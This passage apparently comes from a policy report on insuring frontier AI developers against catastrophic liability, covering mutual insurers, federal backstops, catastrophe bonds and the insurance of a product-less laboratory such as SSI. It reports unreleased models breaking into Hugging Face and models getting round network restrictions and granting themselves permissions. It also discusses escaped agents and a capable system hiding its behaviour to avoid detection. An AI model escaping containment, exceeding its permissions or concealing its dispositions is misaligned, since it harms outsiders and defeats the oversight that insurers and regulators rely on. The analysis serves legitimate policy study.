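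| Acceptable insurers | Any, including captives | Only insurers with a high financial rating, and no captives |

Trout predicts that under the broad requirement, several large insurers would compete for the business. They would make only a modest effort to assess the risk in advance, then adjust their prices as claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it, and the largest developers would insure through their captives. Developers would have more paperwork but would otherwise change little.

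Under the narrow requirement, ordinary insurers would probably not sell enough cover. The insurers Trout spoke to might offer one developer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, but he expects cover to run short well before $2 billion. At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A developer with Anthropic's revenue takes in $200 million in a little over a day, so even this premium would be a weak incentive.

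The law would make the insurer powerful, though, because a developer without cover could not legally operate, much like a reactor that ANI won't insure. An insurer might hesitate to use that power against a company that employs thousands of people and supplies models a government depends on. Trout himself says that halting AI development because nobody will sell the insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory."

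*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes requiring developers to buy private liability insurance. An industry pool would pay for recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. Trout instead wants the developers' joint insurer to concentrate on catastrophes, because he thinks developers' incentives are worst there.

### Who would sell the cover

To fill the gap left by ordinary insurers, Trout would encourage the developers to form a mutual, as electricity companies did with NEIL. If they didn't, the government would create a joint underwriting association, a pool that the law sets up and insurers more or less have to join. Trout sees this threat as a way to push developers towards the mutual.

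| Insurer | Who loses money after an accident | Power over a careless developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurer | Its shareholders and reinsurers | Can refuse cover, but the developer can go elsewhere | Limits far below the possible harm |
| Captive | The developer | None that the developer doesn't give it | No outside check |
| Mutual | All the developers that own it | Strong if the law requires cover and nobody else sells it | Its owners set their own rules |
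| Joint underwriting association | The insurers that have to join | Strong, unless the law makes it accept everyone | High premiums and a hostile relationship |

Trout prefers the mutual because it would return surpluses to its members and could borrow their engineers. He also notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals. Shipowners have insured each other through mutuals for about 170 years, and these now cover more than 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. But customers who form mutuals may already have been unusually careful, which would make mutuals look better at improving safety than they are.

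A legislature would create the association to make sure developers could get cover, and might not let it turn any of them away. If the association had to accept every developer, it would lose its most effective means of pressure and would have to rely on price and conditions.

### The mutual proposed in September 2026

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Lawfare, 2026), Dattani, Trout and Kvist argue for a mutual that would enforce standards, review its members' incidents and pool safety research. All three are from AIUC, which Dattani and Kvist co-founded. AIUC sells the standards-writing and model testing that a mutual would need.

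They argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped for the job, and that most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers without expert investigation. Suppose an escaped agent corrupts the records of 300 hospitals. In court, the developer might settle after four years and admit nothing. A mutual would require it to report the escape promptly to keep its cover, and specialists would work out what went wrong. If the agent had used a stolen login, the mutual could require every member to keep valid logins out of test environments. It could also spend part of the premiums on better monitoring software, which a developer may not want to pay for alone if its rivals will copy it.

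Developers would be reluctant to show rivals their incident logs. Oxford Law Blogs (2025), which discusses a plan to make AI companies share liability for each other's disasters, notes that many of the largest American law firms insure each other despite competing fiercely. This shows that rivals can run a mutual insurer together, but a developer's incident logs could help a competitor train a better model, whereas a law firm's malpractice file would not. The mutual could let only its own staff see the logs and send members a summary without names. With six members, though, most engineers would guess whose AI agent was involved.

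The plan to share liability might not lead to a mutual by itself. Trout notes that American reactor owners have shared the cost of large accidents since 1975, but they set up INPO and NEIL only after Three Mile Island. This is limited evidence, because the accident happened only four years after the cost-sharing began.

### Competition law

Rivals that agree on how to develop their products risk breaking competition law. The McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts the "business of insurance" from much of that law, but not from its ban on boycotts. According to JD Supra, courts decide whether a practice qualifies by considering whether it spreads risk, whether it is integral to the relationship between insurer and customer, and whether it involves only the insurance industry, and no single factor is decisive.

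A mutual that set premiums using its members' combined accident records would probably pass. A rule that nobody may release a model until three rivals approve it would probably fail, because it does little to spread risk and lets AI companies control each other's products. A refusal to insure one developer would fall in between. Trout warns that the mutual could not exclude companies arbitrarily, so it would need to show it had applied the same safety standard to everyone.

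The Justice Department has recently tried to keep the protection narrow. According to May (2026), it said that State Farm and other insurers accused of scheming to avoid fire insurance obligations should not escape scrutiny by claiming legal shields that don't apply to their alleged conduct. The developers could ask the department for its view before they start, through a procedure called a business review letter. ProMarket recommends this procedure for AI companies that cooperate on security, so that the cooperation does not become cover for a cartel. According to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026), a bipartisan Senate bill on how competition law applies to sharing the risks of frontier models went to the Judiciary Committee in July 2026.

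### An insurer captured by its owners

Trout argues that a mutual would be independent enough because no single member could control its board. That protects the members from one reckless rival, but it doesn't protect the public from a bad practice that all the members like.

Suppose six developers own a mutual insurer that covers each of them for $2 billion. A containment test costs each developer $50 million a year, and dropping it would raise a developer's yearly chance of a serious accident by 1 percentage point. If one developer drops the test, the mutual expects to pay another $20 million a year, or about $3.3 million per member. The other five gain nothing from this, so they vote to make that developer keep the test.

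If all six developers drop the test, each saves $50 million a year and pays $20 million more a year for the mutual's extra losses. If an accident would do $20 billion of harm, the expected harm to outsiders rises by $1.2 billion a year. Whether the developers would vote to drop the test depends on who pays for harm above the $2 billion limit. If the law makes each developer pay the other $18 billion after its own accident, dropping the test costs each another $180 million a year on average, and all of them keep it. If the law caps each developer's liability at $2 billion, each saves $30 million a year by dropping it. On these figures, they would drop the test under any cap below $5 billion.

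A mutual's owners would therefore have a strong reason to lobby for a low cap. Trout notes that a cap would reduce premiums, and thinks a high enough cap would weaken precautions only slightly. The example supports him, but Congress might not choose a high cap. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, some people in government and the AI industry oppose any liability shield because they think the fear of liability makes developers manage risk carefully.

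Insurers have also lobbied for safety, for instance by pressing for compulsory airbags in cars. Their interest in doing so depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it took too little care, and courts often judge this by what the rest of the industry does. If one member invents a much better way to contain agents and it becomes normal practice, members without it start losing lawsuits and the mutual pays. A monopoly insurer might therefore prefer that the invention stay unusual.

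Trout would deal with this by making developers liable for specified catastrophes whether or not they were careless. The insurer could then save money only by preventing accidents. He points to American laws of the 1910s that made employers responsible for workplace injuries. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices were improving anyway, so the insurers' work explains at most part of the decline.

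### Private inspectors and public ones

A government that trusts the mutual might neglect its own inspectors, as the NRC did when it cut back its special management inspections because INPO was doing similar work. In his article for a general audience, Trout says that regulating frontier AI "can be largely outsourced to the market", but in his longer paper he says that nuclear self-regulation still needed a public regulator able to revoke licences.

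The main rival plan would keep the government more closely involved by creating an industry body under federal supervision, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. A July 2026 Lawfare article reported that Google had adopted the idea, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted such a body running within the year, and that the White House was reviewing a version that the Treasury secretary had helped to develop.

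The developers' existing safety group, the Frontier Model Forum, would be a weak substitute for either plan. According to another Lawfare article, every major American developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to it, but it has no legal powers and membership is voluntary. A voluntary mutual would have the same problem, because a developer that disliked its standards could leave, set up a captive insurer and keep running its tests as before.

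The two plans could work together. The supervised body could make membership of the mutual compulsory and hear appeals from developers that the mutual refused to insure, so that rivals would not make the final decision on closing a competitor. The body would also need to read the mutual's files and employ enough of its own engineers to notice if all the members had agreed to drop a test.

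## Whether anyone could cover harm on the scale of superintelligence

When Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell its shares to the public, it told investors that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover an AI catastrophe, according to National Law Review, which quotes the filing. Anthropic also said it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. The same filing refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

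Companies that are going public list every danger they can think of, partly so that shareholders can't later sue over one they left out. Anthropic's warning is therefore weak evidence of what its managers expect, but people who sell insurance agree with much of it. According to CSIS, Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, has said that insurers do not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide frontier models.

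An insurer may lack the expertise to judge a risk or the capacity to pay for an accident. Better tests or incident reports could improve its expertise, but an insurer that understands the risk perfectly may still be unable to pay. Which shortage matters more depends on the size of the accident. Accidents could be largest with superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task.

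### How much money there is

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the AIUC-led report that measured silent cover, predicts that a catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. It calls larger catastrophes "all but uninsurable" by private markets. This is an informed judgement, and several of the co-authors work for insurers and brokers. The figures below come from different years and measure different things, but the gaps between them are large enough that this hardly matters.

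| What the figure measures | Amount |
|---|---|
| Highest reported limit on a specialist AI policy | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks | Up to $300 million |
| Money the American nuclear industry would provide for one accident | A little over $16 billion |
| Private insurers' capacity for one AI catastrophe, according to Trout and colleagues | Low tens of billions |
| Insurers' losses from the attacks of September 2001 | $32.5 billion |
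| Insured losses from all natural catastrophes in an average year | $171 billion |
| Modelled loss from an attack on nuclear power plants | Over $240 billion |
| Health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States | Over $10 trillion |

Private insurers could apparently bear losses in the tens of billions of dollars, roughly a hundred times OpenAI's cover. They paid more than $30 billion after the September 2001 attacks, so a shortage of money can't be why they offered OpenAI so little. They didn't know how to judge the risk, or feared what juries might award. Better information could lead them to offer more, but it wouldn't let them cover a $10 trillion loss, which is several hundred times what they could bear.

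Insurance would pay for only part of a disaster's cost. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 money, of which $14 billion was for lives and $42 billion for property. Most of the rest came from frightened people changing their spending. They suggest that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output over five years, partly because insurers would withdraw cover and businesses would stop using AI. That estimate is speculative, since it relies on a comparison with cyber catastrophes. If it is roughly right, liability insurers would never receive claims for most of the loss, because a shopkeeper whose customers stay at home usually can't sue the company that caused the disaster.

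### The tests of insurability

In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published what is now insurers' usual checklist for deciding whether they can cover a new kind of risk. CSIS reports that the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied it to generative AI in 2025 and found that AI failed three of the nine criteria outright. CSIS consistently names two of the three, the maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information, but it gives the third as the frequency of losses in one place and their average size in another. The assessment covered every use of generative AI, including shop chatbots. A catastrophe at a frontier developer would do worse on most of the criteria.

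An insurer needs losses that are independent of each other. Suppose it sells 10,000 policies of $1 million each, and each customer has a 1 per cent chance of a full claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about 100 of them, and almost never more than 130, so it needs about $130 million. If all 10,000 customers use the same AI model and claim only when that model fails, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

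Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, used insurers' public statements about their cover to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that dependence on a few underlying models was the only new obstacle to insurance they found, and that other problems, such as deliberate wrongdoing by the customer, were old ones in a new setting. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments.

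A very large accident would also hurt insurers through their investments. AI companies have produced about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 index of large American companies since ChatGPT was released. An insurer that holds shares would see their value fall at the same time as claims came in.

The insurer also needs to estimate the chance of a loss and its likely size. CSIS lists AI failures that cost from 812 Canadian dollars, for Air Canada's invented discount, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. Pricing based on scenarios would be least reliable for a system more capable than the people who write the scenarios.

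The loss has to be definite, so that the insurer and the policyholder can agree that it happened, what caused it and how much it cost. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion of damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which the insurers said was an act of war, before settling in January 2024. An AI catastrophe could be harder to classify. A terrorist might use one company's model to choose a pathogen and another's to plan the laboratory work, and then do the work himself. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) points out that some harms from AI may also build up gradually. If people slowly lose control of the systems that run an economy, the loss has no clear date, so nobody can say which year's policy covers it.

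The premium has to be affordable. An insurer would charge about $57 billion a year to cover a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss, by the formula used earlier to price a $500 million policy, with a 5 per cent return on capital and 10 per cent expenses. Only $1 billion of that is for the expected loss, and most of the rest pays investors for setting aside $1 trillion. The premium would take more than four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

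Finally, insurance moves money from the many people who had no accident to the few who did, so the first group must be much larger and much richer than the second. A disaster that damages most of the economy leaves no such group to pay the claims.

### Billions, trillions and extinction

A loss of a few billion dollars can meet these tests, though with difficulty. A mutual of six developers, each insured for up to $2 billion, would need no more capital than a large insurer already holds. The developers would still need to agree on prices, and the mutual would need to define which accidents it covered.

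No private insurer could cover a loss of trillions of dollars at an affordable premium and remain solvent. A government can pay far more because it can borrow, tax and print money. American output is about $30 trillion a year, so a $10 trillion loss would equal four months of output. The taxpayers who would eventually pay are often the same people who suffered the loss.

Government cover also doesn't extend to victims abroad. If an American developer's agent shut down hospitals in Brazil and India, Congress would have no obligation to pay the patients. Tran argues that the worst cross-border harms would exceed what any single state could handle, but says rivalry between states makes a shared international scheme hard to agree on. Her paper therefore describes what such a scheme might involve without proposing one.

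Human extinction is different because nobody would be left to make a claim or to pay it. An insurer could promise a trillion dollars to the victims of extinction for a premium close to zero, however likely extinction was, because it would expect to pay nothing. A reader objected to one of the proposals below on similar grounds, commenting that in the catastrophes people worry about "there will be no courts". That could also be true if people survived but an AI system, or whoever controlled it, had taken over the institutions that enforce contracts.

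### Harm above the policy limit

Weil concedes that a premium hardly reflects harm above the policy limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers A and B each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of an accident that costs $500 million, and that B also has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of one that costs $1 trillion. Each buys $500 million of cover, and the insurer holds the full limit as capital, with the same return and expenses as before.

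| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from the $500 million accident | $5 million a year | $5 million a year |
| Expected harm from the $1 trillion accident | None | $1,000 million a year |
| Total expected harm | $5 million a year | $1,005 million a year |
| Expected claims under a $500 million limit | $5 million a year | $5.5 million a year |
| Premium | $33.3 million | $33.9 million |

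B is 201 times as dangerous as A but pays a premium less than 2 per cent higher. An outsider comparing the premiums would reasonably conclude that the developers were about equally safe, even though the insurer had estimated every risk correctly. Raising the limit helps only slowly. With a $2 billion limit, B's expected claims are $7 million a year. With a $50 billion limit, probably more than private insurers could provide, they are $55 million, about 5 per cent of the expected harm.

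The same distortion would affect the insurer's choice of precautions. Suppose one precaution would eliminate B's trillion-dollar risk, while another would halve the chance of the $500 million accident. The first is worth $1 billion a year to the public but only $0.5 million to the insurer. The second is worth $2.5 million a year to each. The insurer would therefore offer a discount five times as large for the second precaution, although the first does the public 400 times as much good.

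A rich developer would have a stronger reason than its insurer to prevent the larger accident. If B had $130 billion to lose, roughly what Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, the trillion-dollar accident would cost it $130 million a year on average, compared with an extra half a million dollars for the insurer.

Trout argues that a liability cap far above $200 billion would probably lead developers to scale back their activity without taking more care, because larger penalties do little to increase spending on safety against rare disasters. If he is right, the law could cap liability well below a trillion dollars and give up little. His claim is theoretical, though, and today's insurance policy limits are hundreds of times lower than $200 billion. The public might also want a developer to scale back if it has a real chance of causing a trillion-dollar loss.

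### A federal backstop

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a layered scheme modelled on the one for nuclear accidents, with much the same tiers as Stetler proposed. It cites a sketch in which the developer's own insurance would provide about $500 million, an industry fund would provide an amount in the low tens of billions, and the federal government would pay above that.

Suppose the industry fund held $20 billion. After a $3 billion accident, private insurance would pay $0.5 billion, the industry would pay $2.5 billion and taxpayers would pay nothing. After a $1 trillion accident, taxpayers would pay $979.5 billion, about 98 per cent. The scheme would compensate victims in both cases, but in the second, nearly all the loss would fall on taxpayers, who had not charged for the risk or inspected the developer. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out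 that the nuclear scheme's cap on liability does not limit the actual risk of harm.

A backstop needs a clear trigger, and CSIS thinks AI makes this difficult. The locations of nuclear reactors are known, whereas a faulty model might cause losses at thousands of businesses with no common regulator. CSIS wants Congress to define in advance what kind of model failure and what size of loss would trigger the backstop, and which official would certify the event. It fears that litigation over the trigger would otherwise take up the programme's first decade. A list of recognised failures would work better for a faulty update that crashes hospital software than for a kind of failure no one had seen before.

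CSIS would enact the backstop last, after a national database had collected enough incidents to set the sums. That order suits accidents that come in many sizes and start small, but it offers no protection if the first very large accident comes before the data. The insurance law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI is insurable would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. CSIS answers that if they are right, the backstop would never trigger and would cost nothing. But a promise of public money can make companies less careful before anyone collects it, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that this has happened with the federal terrorism insurance programme.

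The government may already have implicitly promised to cover harm on this scale, since it could hardly refuse to help the victims of a national disaster. Trout and colleagues argue that a formal commitment would at least let the government ask for something in return, such as security requirements, public reporting or a contribution from developers. Private insurers could not run the government's classified tests of whether models can help build biological weapons or attack computer systems, but the government could give them summary scores.

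### Catastrophe bonds

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, would bring in money from investors outside the insurance industry. A catastrophe bond works like this:

1. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors a yearly sum, called the coupon.
3. If a disaster that the bond defines happens, the separate company releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.
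4. If no such disaster happens before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money in advance, so a payout doesn't depend on the insurer's finances. These bonds already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti and Weil assume that investors in an AI bond would expect to lose 2 per cent a year and would want four to six times that on top, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14 per cent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support a bond of about $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

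Each developer's coupon would include a surcharge that depended on an independent index of its safety practices, so that a careless company paid more. But the bond has a limit like any other policy, and it would treat A and B almost identically. Reti and Weil hope the index would also reduce the chance of extinction-level accidents. That could happen if the people who compile the index look for those dangers, since the investors' money gives them little reason to. (Reti runs a company that measures AI risk, which a market like this would need.)

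Choosing what triggers payment is again the hardest part. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment, but the drafters would have to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses would avoid arguments about which company was responsible, but it would make careful developers pay for careless ones.

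Hurricane bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, but an AI disaster would probably push AI shares down just as a bond covering it stopped paying. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. They also say that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers admit. It could equally mean that investors didn't understand the product. Trout and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because developers know far more than investors about their own models and somebody would still have to pay for a thorough assessment. They note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover.

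### Charging before the accident

Backstops and bonds both pay after a disaster, so neither would help with extinction. Two other proposals would make the developer pay beforehand.

The first is a compulsory federal programme, which Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls the AI Disaster Insurance Program. A developer would pay a fee for every training run above a certain amount of computing power, and the government would cover any disasters. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including people at the developers, would estimate how likely each one was for a model of a given size. The government doesn't need to set aside capital or cap the losses it counts, so it could charge for the whole expected harm. If the experts agreed with the figures above, A would pay $5 million and B $1,005 million.

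The survey has to stop developers understating the danger. Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. The method pays a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ share that respondents predicted)

Suppose respondents are asked whether a model has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a certain disaster. They predict that 10 per cent will say yes, but 30 per cent do. Those who said yes score 1.1 because their answer was more common than predicted, while those who said no score about −0.25 because 70 per cent gave that answer instead of the predicted 90 per cent. Someone who privately knows of a danger tends to expect that others know of it too, so an honest yes gets the best expected score as long as most other people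 are honest. Trout would make most of the respondents independent experts, fine developers heavily for collusion, and ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

This method suits secretive companies because an engineer can report a higher chance of harm without revealing the evidence for it. But it rewards honest answers whether or not they are accurate, so if all the experts share the same mistake about superintelligence, the survey results will contain it too. Trout himself says the method needs more testing.

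Trout notes that governments could not pay for extinction either. The fee would still discourage developers from risking it, because they would pay in advance. But it is hard to decide how much to charge. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the deaths of 340 million Americans would count as a loss of $3,400 trillion. A 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss would mean a fee of $3.4 trillion, which amounts to a ban, while a 1 in 1 million chance would mean $3.4 billion, which a rich developer could pay. The programme would therefore depend on a probability for which experts' estimates may differ by more than a thousandfold.

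Trout would spend the fees on safety research that developers choose together, and the government would add more money to projects that more developers support. Under the formula he recommends, a project that four developers support with $1 million each would receive $16 million in total, while a project that one developer supports with $4 million would receive only $4 million.

The second proposal is Weil's. As Trout explains it, courts would add punitive damages (money beyond the victims' losses) when an accident shows that the developer had also risked a far larger disaster. Suppose an agent corrupts the records of 300 hospitals, and the court finds that the same carelessness had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The court would add $100 million, one ten-thousandth of that loss, to the damages. The developer would then pay for the trillion-dollar risk while it is still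 solvent and a court can still make it do so.

Trout raises several objections. No court has used punitive damages this way, and the Constitution's guarantee of due process may forbid it. Juries would be guessing at probabilities, so awards would vary wildly. Developers might respond by spending more on lawyers than on safety, and they would have another reason to hide near misses. Some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages, so only the developer would have to worry about them there.

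Weil's method also depends on a smaller accident happening first, because a developer whose first serious accident was the trillion-dollar one would never have faced the extra damages. Trout's fee doesn't depend on an earlier accident, but Congress would have to create a new programme and accept the experts' figures.

### Whether a small stake still buys a useful inspector

Trout and colleagues argue that covering risks linked to extinction may help control them, even though nobody can insure extinction itself. An insurer that wants to avoid a $500 million claim will make the developer contain its agents properly, and better containment might also prevent a trillion-dollar accident.

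The size of the benefit depends on how many causes the two kinds of accident share. Suppose the insurer persuades developer B to improve its containment, which halves the chance of the $500 million accident. If 80 per cent of the trillion-dollar accidents would also begin with a containment failure, the same change cuts B's expected harm from $1,005 million to about $603 million a year, though the insurer saves only $2.7 million. If the two kinds of accident have no causes in common, the change cuts expected harm by only $2.5 million.

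Accidents at different nuclear plants can have the same causes. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, so the accident did little harm. Eighteen months later the same sequence happened at Three Mile Island, at nearly full power, and part of the reactor's core melted. Anyone who had made the whole industry learn from the first accident might have prevented the second.

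Judging risk from past accidents works for AI if dangerous systems fail in the same ways as today's systems, only with worse results. The method fails if a capable system has a reason to hide what it would do. Such a system would avoid small accidents that might get it caught, and the insurer would see an improving record and lower the premium while the danger grew.

The insurer's interests can also conflict with the public's during an emergency. Suppose an agent has escaped, and the developer can either shut down all its services for a week or try to catch the agent quietly. A shutdown would cost its customers $300 million, which the policy would have to pay. The quiet attempt has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and failure would cost the world $1 trillion. If the policy's limit is $500 million, the insurer would pay $300 million for the shutdown and an average of $50 million for the quiet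 attempt. The quiet attempt has an expected cost to the public of $100 billion, but an insurer with the power to approve the response would have a financial reason to choose it.

A large insurer would lose much more than its policy limit in a disaster of that size, because its shares would fall and it would face claims on its other policies. That gives it some reason to care about the larger accident. But its rivals would suffer the same losses, and they would benefit from its inspections without paying for them. A pool that includes most of the big insurers would have a stronger reason, since together they would bear most of those losses.

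An inspector with a small financial stake is therefore most useful against accidents like those insurers have already paid for, and least against a first accident that leaves nobody able to learn from it.

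## Insuring a laboratory that has released no product

Insurers learn about a developer from its past accidents and from the models it sells. They have very little of this evidence for a laboratory that does not release its models. The best-known example is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. According to Fortune (2024), the founders pledged "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles".

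### Safe Superintelligence in late 2026

SSI has raised about $8 billion. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting firm FutureSearch, lists $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation, and $5 billion from the chip maker Nvidia in July 2026. Neither SSI nor Nvidia has confirmed the $5 billion figure, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). SSI employs roughly 50 people in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Gross left for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever is now chief executive.

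By 14 November 2026 SSI had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that one of SSI's investors had said in August that a launch was days away, but none followed. FutureSearch thinks there is a 42 per cent chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

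SSI has said little about what it means by safety. Sutskever said in 2024 that he meant "safe like nuclear safety", not content moderation, according to GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?*. His position on releases has softened since. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that going straight to superintelligence was "maybe" still the plan, that any plan would include a gradual release, and that he now placed more importance on deploying AI in stages.

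At least one outsider has seen some of SSI's closely guarded research. Nvidia invested after getting "rare access" to it, according to the companies' joint announcement (NVIDIA, 2026), which does not describe what Nvidia examined. An investor mainly wants to know whether research will succeed rather than whether it is safe, and Nvidia also gains a customer for its computers.

As a private company, SSI has no general duty to tell the public what insurance it holds or who has assessed its safety, so it may have insurance and assessments that outsiders don't know about. The FRONTIER Act would not change this, because its audits would apply only to developers with billions of dollars of revenue, and SSI has no revenue.

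### Harm before release

A company that sells nothing has no customers to sue it, but it can still harm other people. The main risks are that its models damage computers outside the company during a test, that somebody steals a model and uses it, and that an employee misuses one.

The first of these has already happened to a developer. In July 2026, models that OpenAI had not released broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* calls the attack inadvertent. Hundreds of AI agents took part, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the episode a "legitimate AI safety accident and alignment failure". Hindustan Times also mentions a series of security incidents involving OpenAI's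 and Anthropic's technology. Hunton notes that Anthropic has told investors its models have got round network restrictions and given themselves permissions nobody had granted.

The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that a model can harm outsiders before release. It is weaker evidence about SSI, because SSI has published no paper and outsiders don't know whether its models can operate a computer. It also gives little indication of how much a court would make a laboratory pay.

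In the United States, a stranger suing a laboratory would usually have to show that it was negligent, which depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. After the summer of 2026, a laboratory would struggle to argue that an escape was unforeseeable. But American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and they disagree about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. A hospital that lost its records might therefore recover much less than it spent restoring them. The insurer would treat the risk as smaller because the laboratory would owe less, although the harm to the hospital would be the same.

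Victims would find it even harder to recover damages from a laboratory whose model was stolen. Courts often hold only the thief responsible, unless the crime was foreseeable and the precautions were poor. An employer normally pays for harm that employees cause as part of their jobs, but if an engineer used a model to commit fraud for his own benefit, the victims would probably have to show that the laboratory had supervised him carelessly.

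### Who would make the laboratory buy cover

Most of the usual reasons to buy liability insurance come from having customers. A large customer can demand an insurance certificate before it signs a contract, and the contract may require the seller to pay for certain losses. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market filing discloses obligations of this kind with no upper limit. A laboratory with no customers has no customer contracts containing such obligations.

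A laboratory with no revenue must pay the premium out of its investors' money. The insurer also can't set the premium by revenue, its usual measure of a customer's size. It could use computing power instead, but SSI expects to have ten times as much within a year of the Nvidia deal, so a premium set at the start of the policy would soon be far too low.

A clean claims history would hardly help the insurer. If a laboratory has had no accident in two and a half years, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly chance of one is below about 70 per cent. In a related objection, Patel argued to Sutskever that aircraft and software became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. A laboratory and its insurer have fewer failures to learn from if the laboratory releases nothing.

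Some pressure remains:

- Investors can make insurance a condition of their money. American venture capital contracts often require a company to seek directors' and officers' (D&O) cover, which protects the investors' own representatives on the board but would not pay for a hospital's damaged records.
- Landlords usually require general liability cover. It is meant for accidents such as a visitor's fall, and the insurer may now exclude generative AI.
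- Suppliers of computing power could refuse to serve an uninsured laboratory. SSI has used Google's chips and will now use Nvidia's, and both suppliers' groups are also investors in it, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). They would gain from more training, but an attack launched from their machines could embarrass them or lead to lawsuits.
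- California requires employers to insure against injuries to their staff, or to show that they can pay for them. No equivalent rule protects outsiders from a model.

Globes reports that some of SSI's backers are thought to be pressing for progress towards a product. Sutskever argues that staying out of the market spares a laboratory the difficult trade-offs of the "rat race". That is reasonable, and staying out removes one of the distortions that Trout thinks insurers could correct. But Trout also lists tight budgets and the struggle to survive as distortions, and a company without revenue eventually has to raise more money.

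### A worked assessment

Suppose a laboratory has 50 staff, $8 billion from investors and no product. One of its investors insists on liability insurance, so the laboratory asks an insurer for $200 million of cover for one year. At the 6 to 10 per cent that insurers quoted to Trout, the premium would be $12 million to $20 million, which is a lot for a company of 50 people but less than 0.3 per cent of what the laboratory has raised. No insurer's assessment of such a laboratory appears to be public, so each step below is based on practice elsewhere.

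The insurer first chooses the perils, or causes of loss, that the policy covers. It picks the three described above, limits the cover to damage to outsiders' computers and data, and excludes injuries, deaths and anything that happens after release. The precedent is American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which has separate policies for neighbours and contract workers. ANI's small policy for reactors under construction is a poor guide, because a model can do harm during training, whereas a reactor can't have a nuclear accident before it is fuelled.

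For each peril, the insurer decides what to ask for, what to test and what to require:

| Peril | Evidence requested | Insurer's own test | Condition of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model damages outside computers during a test | A list of test environments and what they connect to, and a record of every past escape | 300 staged attempts to escape | Tests without safeguards take place only on isolated machines |
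| Somebody steals a model | The names of everyone who can copy it, and the last outside security review | Specialists try to take a dummy file of the same size | Two people must approve every copy |
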